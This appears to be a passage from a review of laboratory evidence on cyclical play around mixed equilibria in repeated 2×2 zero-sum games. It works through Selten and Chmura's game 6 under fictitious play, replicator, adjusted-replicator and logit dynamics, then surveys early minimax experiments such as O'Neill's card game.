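# Cycling of human play around the mixed equilibrium in repeated zero-sum 2×2 games: the laboratory evidence

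## Mixed equilibria in 2×2 zero-sum games and what counts as cycling

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the 2×2 games considered here, each of two players has two choices, and an opponent who can foresee either choice can exploit it. In matching pennies, for example, two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. For such games, game theory predicts a mixed equilibrium, a fixed pair of choice probabilities at which neither player can gain by changing their own. Some models of gradual adjustment, of which replicator dynamics is the best known, instead predict that the frequencies of the choices will circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

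Researchers have run laboratory experiments on these games since the 1950s, and since the 1990s some have looked for the predicted cycling. "Cycling" covers several different claims: that play rotates, that it rotates in a particular direction, that it rotates around a particular point (which need not be the equilibrium), and that its loops shrink, persist or grow. Evidence on one of these claims often settles little about the others.

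### Game 6 and its equilibrium

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a single game. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, had students at the University of Bonn play twelve games with two choices a side. The sixth has these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 7, 1 | 1, 7 |
| Second row | 3, 5 | 8, 0 |

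The two payoffs in every cell add to 8, so strictly speaking, this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting 4 from every payoff makes it zero-sum without changing how each player's choices compare.

No cell is stable, because in each one a player would gain by switching. If both players choose their first strategy, the column player gets 1 and would get 7 by switching to the second column. The row player then gets 1 and would get 8 by switching to the second row. After that switch, the column player gets 0 and would get 5 by returning to the first column. The row player then gets 3 and would get 7 by returning to the first row, which brings both players back to their first strategies.

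Let p be the probability of the first row and q the probability of the first column. The first row earns the row player 7q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 6q on average, and the second earns 3q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 5q. These are equal at q = 7/11, about 0.636. The first column earns the column player 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p on average, and the second earns 7p. These are equal at p = 5/11, about 0.455. At these probabilities the row player expects 53/11 points a round (about 4.82) and the column player 35/11 (about 3.18).

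Each player can reach the same numbers by maximizing their worst-case expected payoff. Always choosing the first row guarantees the row player only 1, and always choosing the second guarantees only 3. If the row player chooses the first row with probability p, the expected payoff is 3 + 4p against the first column and 8 − 7p against the second. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 5/11, where the row player expects 53/11 whatever the column player does. This is the row player's maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff. By the same reasoning, the column player's maximin strategy is q = 7/11.

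In zero-sum games, maximin strategies are always equilibrium strategies, so nobody can tell from average choices whether people were guarding against the worst outcome or responding to their opponents' choices. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, tested two games in which the equilibrium and maximin mixtures differ, and found that equilibrium predicted choices better than maximin in every treatment.

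When q is exactly 7/11, the two rows and any mixture of them earn the same expected payoff, so the row player has no positive reason to prefer p = 5/11 to 1/2 or to 1. Osborne (2004) explains in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that a player's expected payoff is linear in her own probability. Here it is 8 − 5q + p(11q − 7), which is highest at one end of p's range unless it is flat. A genuine mixture is therefore never the unique best reply. The equilibrium value p = 5/11 keeps the column player indifferent and depends only on the column player's payoffs. If the row player's 7 became a 9 and nothing else changed, the equilibrium p would stay at 5/11 while q fell to 7/13.

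In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), a Nobel seminar by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, John Harsanyi called mixed equilibria "potentially unstable" because each player has infinitely many alternative best replies. His remedy was to show that almost any mixed equilibrium can be interpreted as one in which every player strictly prefers their choice, in a game whose payoffs fluctuate slightly at random. This gives players a reason for each choice, but it does not explain how players who start with the wrong frequencies would find the right ones.

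### The square and the direction of best replies

The state of play is a point in a unit square, with the share of row players choosing the first row, p, on the horizontal axis and the share of column players choosing the first column, q, on the vertical axis. A vertical line at p = 5/11 and a horizontal line at q = 7/11 cross at the equilibrium and divide the square into four quadrants. Row players gain by switching to the first row when q exceeds 7/11, and column players gain by switching to the first column when p is below 5/11.

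| Quadrant | Better row | Better column | Push on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | First | First | Right and up |
| Upper right | First | Second | Right and down |
| Lower right | Second | Second | Left and down |
| Lower left | Second | First | Left and up |

Taken in order, the pushes move the state clockwise. That direction depends on how the strategies are labeled. Selten and Chmura point out that swapping the two rows turns a game with clockwise best replies into one with counterclockwise best replies. The relevant test in an experiment is whether the state turns in the direction of the best replies for that game, on those axes.

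In every quadrant, one side moves back towards its equilibrium share while the other moves away. In the upper right, q falls towards 7/11 while p, already above 5/11, rises further. This makes play turn around the centre instead of approaching it directly. It also means that best-reply directions alone cannot determine whether the loops shrink or grow, which depends on how strongly each side responds at each distance from the centre.

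Incentives are small near the equilibrium. The first row's advantage is 11q − 7 points, so when q is 0.1 above its equilibrium value, a row player gains 1.1 points a round by choosing the first row. That is worth less than two euro cents at the Bonn laboratory's rate of 1.6 cents a point.

### What successive rounds should look like

Static equilibrium theory predicts how often a player makes each choice on average. It also requires that both choices win equally often and that each choice is an independent draw, unaffected by anything that happened earlier. Walker and Wooders set out these two requirements in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, a study of where tennis professionals aim their serves.

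Independence implies that every movement in the square is as frequent as its reverse. In game 6, for example, one row player and one column player at equilibrium play first row and first column with probability 5/11 × 7/11 = 35/121, and first row and second column with probability 20/121. The chance of the first outcome followed by the second is the product of these probabilities, about 4.8 per cent, and so is the chance of the reverse order. The same reasoning applies to any two states. Physicists call this condition detailed balance, and Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, treat it as the classical prediction against which to test for cycles. Rotation here means movement of the state in one direction around a point minus movement in the opposite direction, and its expected value under static theory is zero.

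Play can move a great deal from round to round even when its average rotation is zero. The pair just described would make a clockwise quarter-turn between corners of the square in about 25 per cent of rounds and a counterclockwise one in another 25 per cent. Some stretches will contain complete loops by chance, and in a finite record the two directions will seldom balance exactly. To count as evidence of cycling, a surplus in one direction must recur across independent groups more often than chance would allow.

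Some departures from independence produce no rotation. Walker and Wooders found that even the best tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often for a random process. But over a long record, a player switches from left to right about as often as from right to left, so if the switches are unrelated to the opponent's behaviour, clockwise and counterclockwise turns still cancel. Rotation requires at least one side's choices to depend on what the other side did. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined an earlier constant-sum experiment and found that several players' choices varied significantly with their opponents' past moves.

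### Orbits, spirals, wandering and the average

Surplus clockwise movement in a record can reflect an orbit, an inward spiral or an outward spiral. On an orbit, the state circles at a constant distance from the centre. On an inward spiral, the loops shrink and play converges. On an outward spiral, the loops grow and carry the state towards the edges of the square, where one player almost always makes the same choice. Aimless wandering may take the state just as far from the centre, but its clockwise and anticlockwise turns cancel. To tell these patterns apart, an experimenter needs to count the net turns and compare the size of the loops in early and late rounds.

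Even together, the two measurements are not conclusive. If play tends to spiral inwards but people choose partly at random, their random choices keep pushing the state back outwards, so rotation persists at a steady average size even though there is no closed orbit. The choice of centre also matters, because a small loop around another point may not enclose the equilibrium at (5/11, 7/11), and a count of turns about the equilibrium would then miss that loop.

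Averages over time do not show whether or how play cycles. Shuffling the rounds of a 200-round record removes any systematic rotation but leaves the average p and q unchanged. Reversing the record also leaves them unchanged, although it turns clockwise movement into counterclockwise movement and an inward spiral into an outward one. Cycling can even bring the averages closer to equilibrium, because time spent above the equilibrium share offsets time spent below it.

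Selten and Chmura (2005), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, the working paper that preceded their article, reported averages of 0.445 and 0.596 in game 6, close to the predicted 0.455 and 0.636. They presumed that players were learning in complex ways that differed from person to person, and did not claim that any player kept to one mixture for all 200 rounds. Xu and Wang (2010), in *Social Spiral Pattern in Experimental 2x2 Games*, observed that experimenters had tended to read a mixed equilibrium as the overall distribution of an irregular random process. They then reported net circulation in existing 2×2 data.

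### Populations and fixed pairs

A share of 5/11 can describe one person who randomises in every round, or a large population in which 5/11 of the members always choose the first row and the rest never do. Osborne treats the two as equivalent, because a player matched with a random member of the population faces the same odds either way. The state is constant when habits are fixed and fluctuates randomly when individuals randomise, but net rotation is zero in both cases.

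The population reading goes back to John Nash's dissertation, which Jörgen Weibull quoted at length in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. Nash imagined a population for each role, from which players are drawn at random to play each other. They need not understand the game, but they gather experience of which choices give higher payoffs. He concluded that their average behaviour forms an equilibrium. His argument assumes that each choice has "a stable average frequency". If the frequencies are stable, experienced players will drop any choice with a lower payoff, and equilibrium follows. Under replicator dynamics, however, the frequencies need not become stable.

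Random matching reproduces this picture on a small scale in the laboratory by pairing each subject with a new opponent from the other population in every round. In Selten and Chmura's sessions, four row players and four column players were matched this way for 200 rounds, and each subject learned the opponent's choice after every round. With four people a side, p and q can each take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so the state moves on a grid of 25 points. The equilibrium would need 1.8 row players in the first row and about 2.5 column players in the first column, so a group can never be exactly at equilibrium. At every point of the grid, each player has a strictly better choice against the current shares. Chance also has a large effect in groups this small. If all four row players mixed independently at 5/11, p would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is a full step of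 the grid. Subjects also see only one opponent's choice, not the share, so they learn about q slowly. Friedman and Zhao compared random pairing with population-mean matching, which removes the randomness of pairing by matching each subject against the average choice of the other population. The equilibrium mixtures predicted behaviour relatively well under population-mean matching.

In fixed pairs, the same two subjects play each other throughout. In any round, p and q are each either 0 or 1, so the state jumps among the four corners of the square. An experimenter can average over blocks of rounds to get points inside the square, but this blurs any cycle shorter than a block. Another method is to compare how often the state moves from one corner to another with how often it makes the reverse move. *Human Social Cycling Spectrum* (2020) recommends a comparison of this kind for long fixed-pair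 games because an asymmetry under time reversal remains measurable even when the series is highly random.

In a fixed pair, a subject can also study one opponent's habits and suspect that the opponent is doing the same, so rotation may come from two people trying to outguess each other. In randomly matched groups, rotation comes from shifts in the share of subjects choosing each action as several people react to changing opponents, which is closer to what population models describe. But random matching yields fewer independent observations, because members of a group influence one another. The 96 subjects who played game 6 provide twelve independent records, whereas fixed pairs would have provided 48, each with a much coarser measure of the state.

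## What replicator dynamics and rival models of adjustment predict

In game 6, the first row's advantage over the second is 11q − 7 points, and the first column's is 5 − 11p. These incentives push play clockwise around the equilibrium at p = 5/11, q = 7/11, but they don't determine whether the loops grow, shrink or stay the same size. Since 1951, economists and biologists have proposed several models of how people respond to such incentives. The models predict the same direction of play but differ in most other respects.

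### Fictitious play

The earliest of these models is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that the opponent plays a fixed mixture, estimates that mixture from the opponent's past choices, and plays the best reply to the estimate. In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that the running averages of the players' choices converge to equilibrium in every two-person zero-sum game.

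Suppose both players of game 6 open with their first strategy, choose simultaneously in every round, and repeat their last choice when their two strategies look equally good. The row player picks the first row whenever the column player has chosen the first column in more than 7/11 of past rounds. The column player picks the first column whenever the row player has chosen the first row in fewer than 5/11 of them. Play then visits the four corners of the square in clockwise order. The first circuit takes 12 rounds, the second 33 and the third 49. The row player's running share of first-row choices is 0.17, 0.31 and 0.36 at the end of these circuits, and it approaches 0.455 as play continues.

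The averages spiral inwards, but the choices never settle. After n rounds, one more round moves an average by only about 1/n. These steps shrink faster than the loops do, so each loop takes more rounds than the one before.

Robinson's theorem doesn't usefully limit how long convergence takes. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the players' combined gain from best replying to each other's averages would fall at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game in which each player has ten choices and the gain falls no faster than 1/∛t. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built zero-sum games in which the gain falls as slowly as any chosen root of 1/t. Those games are far larger than the 2×2 games here, but even in game 6 the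 row player's average is 0.09 from equilibrium after 94 rounds.

Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that players update their beliefs in a different order in Brown's process than in the modern one, and that Brown's order makes convergence much easier to prove in some classes of games.

### Replicator dynamics for two populations

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in its population. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund applied it to two populations in 1981, in a study of Richard Dawkins's "Battle of the Sexes", where males are faithful or philandering and females are "coy" (they insist on a long courtship) or "fast". Philanderers do well among fast females, coy females among philanderers, faithful males among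 coy females, and fast females among faithful males, so the best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies.

In game 6, the average payoff in the row population is p(1 + 6q) + (1 − p)(8 − 5q). The first row beats this average by (1 − p)(11q − 7). Multiplying by the current share p gives the rate at which the share changes, and the same steps for the columns give the second equation:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(11q − 7)

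dq/dt = q(1 − q)(5 − 11p)

The factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) slow the movement near the edges of the square. On an edge the corresponding factor is zero, so a strategy that nobody uses can never return. This causes no problem in an infinite population, but it is a serious restriction in a laboratory group of four, where all four players often make the same choice by chance.

People can produce these equations by imitation. Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) describes a rule under which each person occasionally looks at another member of the same population and copies a more successful strategy with a probability proportional to the gain. A large population that follows this rule obeys the replicator equation. Selten and Chmura's subjects learned their opponent's choice after each round, but not how others in their own role were doing, so reinforcement learning,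 in which people repeat choices that have paid them well, is a more plausible explanation for their behavior. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the expected motion in some reinforcement models is closely related to the replicator equation.

### Why the orbits close

To see where the two equations lead, consider the quantity

V = 5 ln p + 6 ln(1 − p) + 7 ln q + 4 ln(1 − q).

The rate of change of V is (5/p − 6/(1 − p)) dp/dt + (7/q − 4/(1 − q)) dq/dt. Substituting the two equations of motion for dp/dt and dq/dt introduces the factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), which cancel the denominators. This leaves (5 − 11p)(11q − 7) + (7 − 11q)(5 − 11p), which is zero, so V stays constant as the state moves.

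V has a single peak, at the equilibrium, and falls without limit towards every edge of the square. The curves along which V is constant are nested closed loops around the equilibrium. None of these loops contains a resting point, so the state travels round its loop for ever. On the loop where q peaks at 0.9, for example, q falls as low as about 0.29 and p ranges from 0.16 to 0.78.

Hofbauer and Sigmund give the corresponding constant for zero-sum games of any size in which the equilibrium uses every strategy. They also report, more generally, that apart from changes in speed, the two-population replicator equation preserves area (or volume, in larger games), so no mixed equilibrium can attract all nearby states.

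The replicator equation does not pull play toward any particular loop. A small disturbance moves the state to a neighbouring loop, where it stays until the next disturbance. The size of the loop therefore depends on where play began and how it has been disturbed since. With no pull back to a particular loop, even a weak systematic tendency inward or outward will eventually destroy the closed loops.

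### Frequency and averages

Close to the equilibrium, write p = 5/11 + u and q = 7/11 + v, where u and v are small. The factor p(1 − p) is then about 30/121 and q(1 − q) about 28/121, so the equations reduce to

du/dt = (30/11)v

dv/dt = −(28/11)u.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²u/dt² = −(840/121)u, which also describes small swings of a pendulum. The angular frequency is √840/11, or about 2.63 radians per unit of time. Dividing by 2π gives 0.42 cycles per unit of time, the figure Xu and colleagues list for this game.

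The same derivation works for any 2×2 game in which best replies cycle. If the row player's advantage changes by A points as q goes from 0 to 1, and the column player's changes by B points as p goes from 0 to 1, the angular speed is the square root of AB p\*(1 − p\*)q\*(1 − q\*), where p\* and q\* are the equilibrium shares. Play therefore circles faster when the stakes are larger and more slowly when the equilibrium is near an edge.

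The formula holds for small loops, and larger ones take longer because the state slows down near the corners. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986) worked out the speed for a symmetric game equivalent to matching pennies in *The "Battle of the Sexes"*. Their integral implies that a loop reaching halfway from the centre to the edge takes 7 per cent longer than a tiny one, and one reaching nine-tenths of the way takes 45 per cent longer.

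The time averages of p and q over a complete orbit equal their equilibrium values, whatever the size of the loop. Dividing the first equation of motion by p(1 − p) makes the left side the rate of change of ln(p/(1 − p)) and the right side 11q − 7. After a full orbit p returns to its starting value, and so does ln(p/(1 − p)). Therefore 11q − 7 must average zero, which means that q averages 7/11. Dividing the second equation by q(1 − q) shows in the same way that p averages 5/11.

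The rate of change of ln(1 − p) is −p(11q − 7), which must also average zero over an orbit. The average of pq is therefore 7/11 times the average of p, or 35/121, exactly how often players at equilibrium would choose the first row and first column together. The frequencies of the other three cells and the average payoffs also match equilibrium. A researcher with only the totals from a whole number of orbits could not distinguish perpetual cycling from equilibrium play, even by checking whether the two sides' choices are correlated within rounds.

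### Model time and experimental rounds

The figure of 0.42 cycles is per unit of model time, and the model does not specify how many experimental rounds make up one unit. Multiplying both equations by the same constant changes the speed of travel but not the orbits. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the replicator equation from an imitation rule and found such a constant, which depends on how strongly payoffs influence the decision to copy. Its value for human subjects is unknown. Game 6 would complete a circuit every 2.4 rounds if a time unit were one round, and every 24 rounds if it were ten.

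The unknown constant cancels in a comparison of two games, provided that people adjust equally fast in both. In Selten and Chmura's game 1, the equilibrium lies near a corner, at p = 1/11 and q = 10/11. The predicted angular speed around it is 10/11 radians per time unit, or 0.145 cycles. The replicator equation therefore predicts that play will cycle 2.9 times as often in game 6 as in game 1. A and B both equal 11 in all twelve of their games, so the predicted differences in frequency come entirely from the position of the equilibrium.

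Comparing games with different stakes requires a further assumption, because people may respond to a payoff difference in proportion to the amounts at stake. To address this in *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games*, Wang and Xu (2018) rescaled the payoffs from the Michigan experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx so that A and B equal one in every game. They described the rescaling as a suggestion that needed more testing.

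### Adjusted replicator dynamics

John Maynard Smith proposed a variant of the replicator dynamics in 1982 that divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff. A strategy with a one-point advantage then grows faster in a population that earns three points on average than in one that earns ten. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that this version also arises from imitation when each person observes a very large number of others before deciding whether to switch strategies.

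At the equilibrium of game 6, the row population averages 53/11 points and the column population 35/11. Dividing each population's linear equation by its average payoff changes the coefficients to 30/53 and −4/5. The angular speed falls to about 0.67 radians, or 0.107 cycles, per time unit. The linear equations still describe closed loops, and Xu and colleagues used them to predict that the radius would not change over time.

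The full equations give a different answer. The two populations' average payoffs add up to 8, so when one average rises the other falls, and the two sides speed up and slow down at different points of the loop. Let M be the row population's average payoff, and weight the two halves of V by the equilibrium payoffs:

W = 53[5 ln p + 6 ln(1 − p)] + 35[7 ln q + 4 ln(1 − q)].

Under the adjusted equations, W changes at the rate 8(11p − 5)²(11q − 7)² / (M(8 − M)). This rate is positive everywhere inside the square except on the lines p = 5/11 and q = 7/11, where it is zero, and the state crosses those lines without staying on them. W peaks at the equilibrium, so the state must spiral inwards to it.

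Traulsen and colleagues obtained the same result for matching pennies, with closed orbits under the standard equation and an inward spiral under the adjusted one. In a game with a single population, dividing by the average payoff would change only the speed of play along its path. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, explains that with two populations it also changes the path, because their average payoffs differ and no single rescaling of time can account for both divisions.

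The inward pull is weak near the centre. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, showed that in the symmetric game the pull grows with the cube of the distance from equilibrium. The same holds in game 6. A loop in which p moves 0.1 to either side of its equilibrium share loses about 5 per cent of its width in one circuit, and a loop half as wide loses just over 1 per cent. A laboratory session allows only a handful of circuits, so such a small loop would be very hard to tell from a closed orbit.

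Adding a constant to every payoff changes the adjusted model's predictions but not the standard model's. In game 6, for example, adding 10 points would lower the adjusted frequency from 0.107 to 0.030. In a strictly zero-sum game, either one side's average payoff is negative or both averages are zero, so the adjusted model needs some background payoff before it makes sense. The adjusted model also predicts a larger difference between games, with game 6 cycling 6.7 times as often as game 1, compared with 2.9 times in the standard model.

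### Updating in discrete steps

The equations above describe continuous change, but players in most experiments move simultaneously, once a round. In the usual discrete version of the replicator equation, each strategy's share next period is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Adding a constant background payoff, c, to both the strategy's payoff and the average makes the steps smaller.

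Discrete steps turn the closed orbits into outward spirals. Each step is a straight line in the direction of movement at its starting point. On a circular orbit that direction is along the tangent, so the step ends outside the circle. If the linear equations give an angular movement of ω per step, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + ω²).

In game 6 with no background payoff, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 21 per cent a step when play is near it, and a circuit takes between ten and eleven steps. With a background payoff of 100 points, a circuit takes about 248 steps, during which the loop grows by 8 per cent. Smaller steps weaken the outward drift but never remove it. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer credit Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin with the general result of 1983 that a mixed equilibrium in this kind of game is always unstable in discrete time.

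The outward spiral depends on the two populations moving at the same time. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a version in which the column population responds to the row population's new share instead of its old one. This version preserves area, as the continuous equation does, so its loops do not expand even though the payoffs are the same.

Outward and inward tendencies can also balance at a particular distance from the centre. In Maynard Smith and Hofbauer's genetic model of the Battle of the Sexes, which has separate generations, small loops grow and large ones shrink, so all play ends up on one loop, called a limit cycle. Unlike the loops of the replicator equation, this one does not depend on where play began. When selection is weak, it lies close to one of Schuster and Sigmund's closed orbits, the one that reaches about two-thirds of the way from the centre to the edge.

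### Logit dynamics and quantal response equilibrium

In logit dynamics, people choose noisy best replies: they pick the better strategy more often than the worse one, and increasingly so as the difference between them grows. In game 6 the equations are

dp/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(11q − 7))) − p

dq/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(5 − 11p))) − q.

The fraction in each equation is the share of people who would choose the first strategy if everyone reconsidered now, and the actual share moves towards it. The parameter λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows the model approaches one in which people always choose the best reply.

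The state comes to rest where each population's noisy replies reproduce the current shares. This point is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It differs from the ordinary equilibrium because noise alters the incentives. In game 6, random choices by column players pull q from 0.636 towards 1/2. The second row then becomes the better choice, so row players use the first row less than 5/11 of the time. At λ = 1 the rest point is (0.416, 0.605), with p further from 1/2 than in the ordinary equilibrium.

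Under the linear equations, play near the rest point circles it at a speed proportional to λ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), while its distance from the rest point shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every time unit. Play therefore always spirals inwards, and λ determines how many turns it makes on the way.

| λ | Chance of choosing a strategy worth one point more | Rest point (p, q) | Cycles per time unit | Distance left after one circuit |
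|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | (0.462, 0.498) | 0.04 | Almost none |
| 1 | 73% | (0.416, 0.605) | 0.42 | 9% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | (0.450, 0.635) | 4.19 | 79% |

Under logit dynamics, very noisy players go almost straight to their rest point, while players who are more sensitive to payoffs circle it many times first. The loops shrink much faster than under the adjusted replicator equation, which barely shrinks small loops. Players can also return to an abandoned strategy, because everyone always has some chance of choosing it. At λ = 1 the rest point is about 0.05 from the ordinary equilibrium, a fifth of the smallest possible change in a strategy's share in a group of four. An experimenter would need to average over many periods to detect this difference.

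### How random choice can sustain a spiral

If an infinite population followed the logit equations, its rotation would die away. A small group behaves differently because its shares keep fluctuating by chance. In a simplified model, each round might turn the state 10 degrees clockwise and bring it 5 per cent closer to the centre. Without chance, the state's distance from the centre would fall to 16 per cent of its original value in one 36-round circuit.

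Suppose that random choices also push the state in every round, with a standard deviation of 0.05 along each axis. Each round, these pushes add 0.005 to the expected squared distance from the centre, while the inward pull removes 9.75 per cent of the squared distance. The two effects balance when the squared distance is about 0.051, or a distance of 0.23. The pushes are equally likely to turn the state either way, so it goes on turning clockwise by about 10 degrees a round on average for as long as the game lasts.

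A noisy inward spiral and the closed orbits of the replicator equation can both produce loops of steady size, but changing the group size can distinguish them. In the noisy spiral, the variance of the random pushes is inversely proportional to the number of people, so quadrupling the group would halve the typical distance from equilibrium in this example. Under the replicator equation for a large population, the size of the loops depends on the starting point instead.

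Noise has a larger effect under the adjusted replicator equation because the pull towards equilibrium is so weak near the centre. Cremer and colleagues simulated the equation with 100 individuals in each population, starting every run at equilibrium. By about 50 generations the states had spread into a stable cloud around the centre, with nearly uniform density in the middle, and the cloud persisted after 100. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the runs had lost a strategy by then. Because the pull grows with the cube of the distance from the centre, quadrupling the population would shrink the cloud's typical radius by only about 30 per cent.

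Chance can also reverse an inward pull. Traulsen and colleagues found that simulated play under the adjusted model's rule moves outwards on average below a critical population size and inwards above it. Under their imitation rule, which leads to the standard replicator equation in an infinite population, play drifts outwards at every finite size. Claussen showed that this holds in general for imitation based on payoff differences between pairs of individuals. Strictly closed orbits therefore occur only in an infinite population, and a finite group following the same rule would slowly spiral outwards.

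### The predictions compared

In all of these models, players respond to the same best-reply incentives, so clockwise rotation in game 6 would not favour any one model. Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, met the same difficulty in rock-paper-scissors, where fifteen models all predicted the observed direction. The models are easier to tell apart by the radius, centre and frequency they predict. The frequencies below apply to small loops in game 6, and a "time unit" may differ in length between models.

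| Model | Direction | Radius | Centre (p, q) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent equilibrium play | No net rotation | No loops, only random scatter | (0.455, 0.636) | Zero |
| Fictitious play | Clockwise | Running averages spiral in; choices keep visiting the corners | (0.455, 0.636) | Falls as play goes on |
| Replicator, continuous time | Clockwise | Constant; depends on the starting point | (0.455, 0.636) | 0.42 per time unit |
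| Adjusted replicator | Clockwise | Shrinks, very slowly near the centre | (0.455, 0.636) | 0.107 per time unit |
| Replicator, simultaneous discrete steps | Clockwise | Grows | (0.455, 0.636) | 0.094 per step with no background payoff; lower with one |
| Logit, λ = 1 | Clockwise | Shrinks quickly | (0.416, 0.605) | 0.42 per time unit; rises with λ |
| Logit, λ = 1, in a small group | Clockwise | Steady on average; smaller in larger groups | Near (0.416, 0.605) | Roughly as for logit without noise |

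## Early minimax experiments, 1957 to 1997

The first experimenters on zero-sum games measured average choice frequencies to test whether people play as game theory prescribes. They called this prediction the minimax hypothesis because equilibrium and maximin strategies coincide in these games. For most of the next 40 years, few experimenters asked whether the two players' choices moved around the equilibrium in one direction. Their tests could not detect such movement, although some of their data could have been used to look for it.

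### Players who did not know the game

The psychologist William Estes reported one of the earliest tests in 1957 and concluded that game theory was no substitute for a theory of behaviour based on experiments. Ken Binmore, an economist who worked on the later Michigan experiment, objected that Estes had studied only two subjects and had not told them they were in a game. People who do not know they have an opponent have no reason to guard against one, so their choices are poor evidence against minimax.

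In *Analysis of two person game situations*, Richard Atkinson and Patrick Suppes also withheld information from the players. On each trial exactly one of two players was "correct", with a probability that depended on both players' responses. This made the game constant-sum, but they did not show the players the payoffs or tell them what the other player had done. Atkinson and Suppes acknowledged that a subject in this position should see the task as a series of decisions against an unknown opponent rather than as a known 2×2 game.

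Other experimenters replaced one of the players with a program. In work Bernhardt Lieberman reported in 1962, for example, people played against a fixed equilibrium mixture, and their own choices did not match the equilibrium. But against such an opponent, every choice in the equilibrium mixture earns the same on average, so subjects lost nothing by departing from the equilibrium proportions. The program also never reacted to them, so any cycling would have had to come from the human side alone, without the mutual adjustment that produces cycling in the models.

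### O'Neill's card game

Barry O'Neill published a cleaner test in 1987. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and each show one card at the same time. The row player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different non-joker cards, and the column player wins otherwise.

| Row player's card | Against ace | Against two | Against three | Against joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
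| Ace | Column wins | Row wins | Row wins | Column wins |
| Two | Row wins | Column wins | Row wins | Column wins |
| Three | Row wins | Row wins | Column wins | Column wins |
| Joker | Column wins | Column wins | Column wins | Row wins |

A win pays 5 and a loss costs 5, whichever cards produce the result. Because there are only two possible outcomes, a player's attitude to risk does not affect the best strategy.

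The three plain cards are interchangeable, so merging them gives a 2×2 game of joker against plain card. If the column player shows the joker with probability j and divides the remaining probability equally among the plain cards, the row player wins with probability j by showing the joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by showing a plain card. These are equal at j = 0.4. The same calculation for the column player also gives 0.4, so each side should show the joker in 40 per cent of rounds and each plain card in 20 per cent. The row player should win 40 per cent of rounds.

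O'Neill had 25 pairs of subjects play 105 rounds each, face to face and always against the same opponent. The average card frequencies and the two sides' shares of wins were close to the minimax predictions. The lecture slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* list frequencies of 0.221 and 0.215 for the row players' first two cards, against a predicted 0.2.

Individual subjects fitted less well. If everyone had shown the joker independently with probability 0.4, the standard deviation of their individual frequencies over 105 rounds would have been about 5 percentage points. The actual frequencies varied more. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, lists excess variation between subjects as a common finding in this literature, along with unequal winning rates across strategies and serial correlation in choices.

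Okano's own replication, with 18 pairs of individuals at the University of Tokyo, produced the same contrast. He replaced the card names with colours because O'Neill's subjects had been drawn to the ace. Over 132 rounds, the frequency of every combination of choices was within about two percentage points of the prediction, and a chi-squared test on the pooled combinations did not reject minimax. But winning rates differed between strategies, and choices depended on earlier rounds.

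### Dependence on past moves

Brown and Rosenthal reanalyzed O'Neill's data in 1990 and found less support for minimax than he had. Their chi-squared tests rejected minimax at virtually any significance level, even for the pooled frequencies. With 2,625 rounds in the data, small deviations are enough for rejection. A frequency of 0.221 is only 2.1 percentage points above the prediction, but 2.7 standard errors. O'Neill replied in 1991, objecting to rejecting a theory merely because it is not exactly correct.

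The evidence on successive rounds is harder to dismiss as a small error. Brown and Rosenthal found strong serial correlation in players' choices, and several players responded significantly to their opponents' past moves. They took this to mean that the players did not believe they were facing minimax opponents. Someone who thinks the opponent draws each card independently from a fixed mixture has nothing to gain by studying past cards. Behaviour also did not move closer to minimax as players gained experience, which counts against the explanation that O'Neill stopped the game too early. Binmore and his colleagues later disputed using independence as a test of minimax.

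One possible explanation is that people try to follow the equilibrium mixture but randomise badly. Okano cites psychological research in which people trying to produce random sequences alternated too often and balanced the frequencies over short stretches. This could account for serial correlation in a player's own choices, but not for responses to the opponent. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, tested the explanation more directly by having subjects in O'Neill's game reveal the mixtures they intended to play, and found that these were not minimax either.

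### Why serial dependence need not produce rotation

A player's choices are serially dependent if they vary with that player's own earlier choices. This differs from responding to the opponent's earlier choices, and both differ from rotation, which concerns how the two players' choices move together. Matching pennies, where the row player wins if the faces match, is simple enough to show how one of these patterns can occur without the others.

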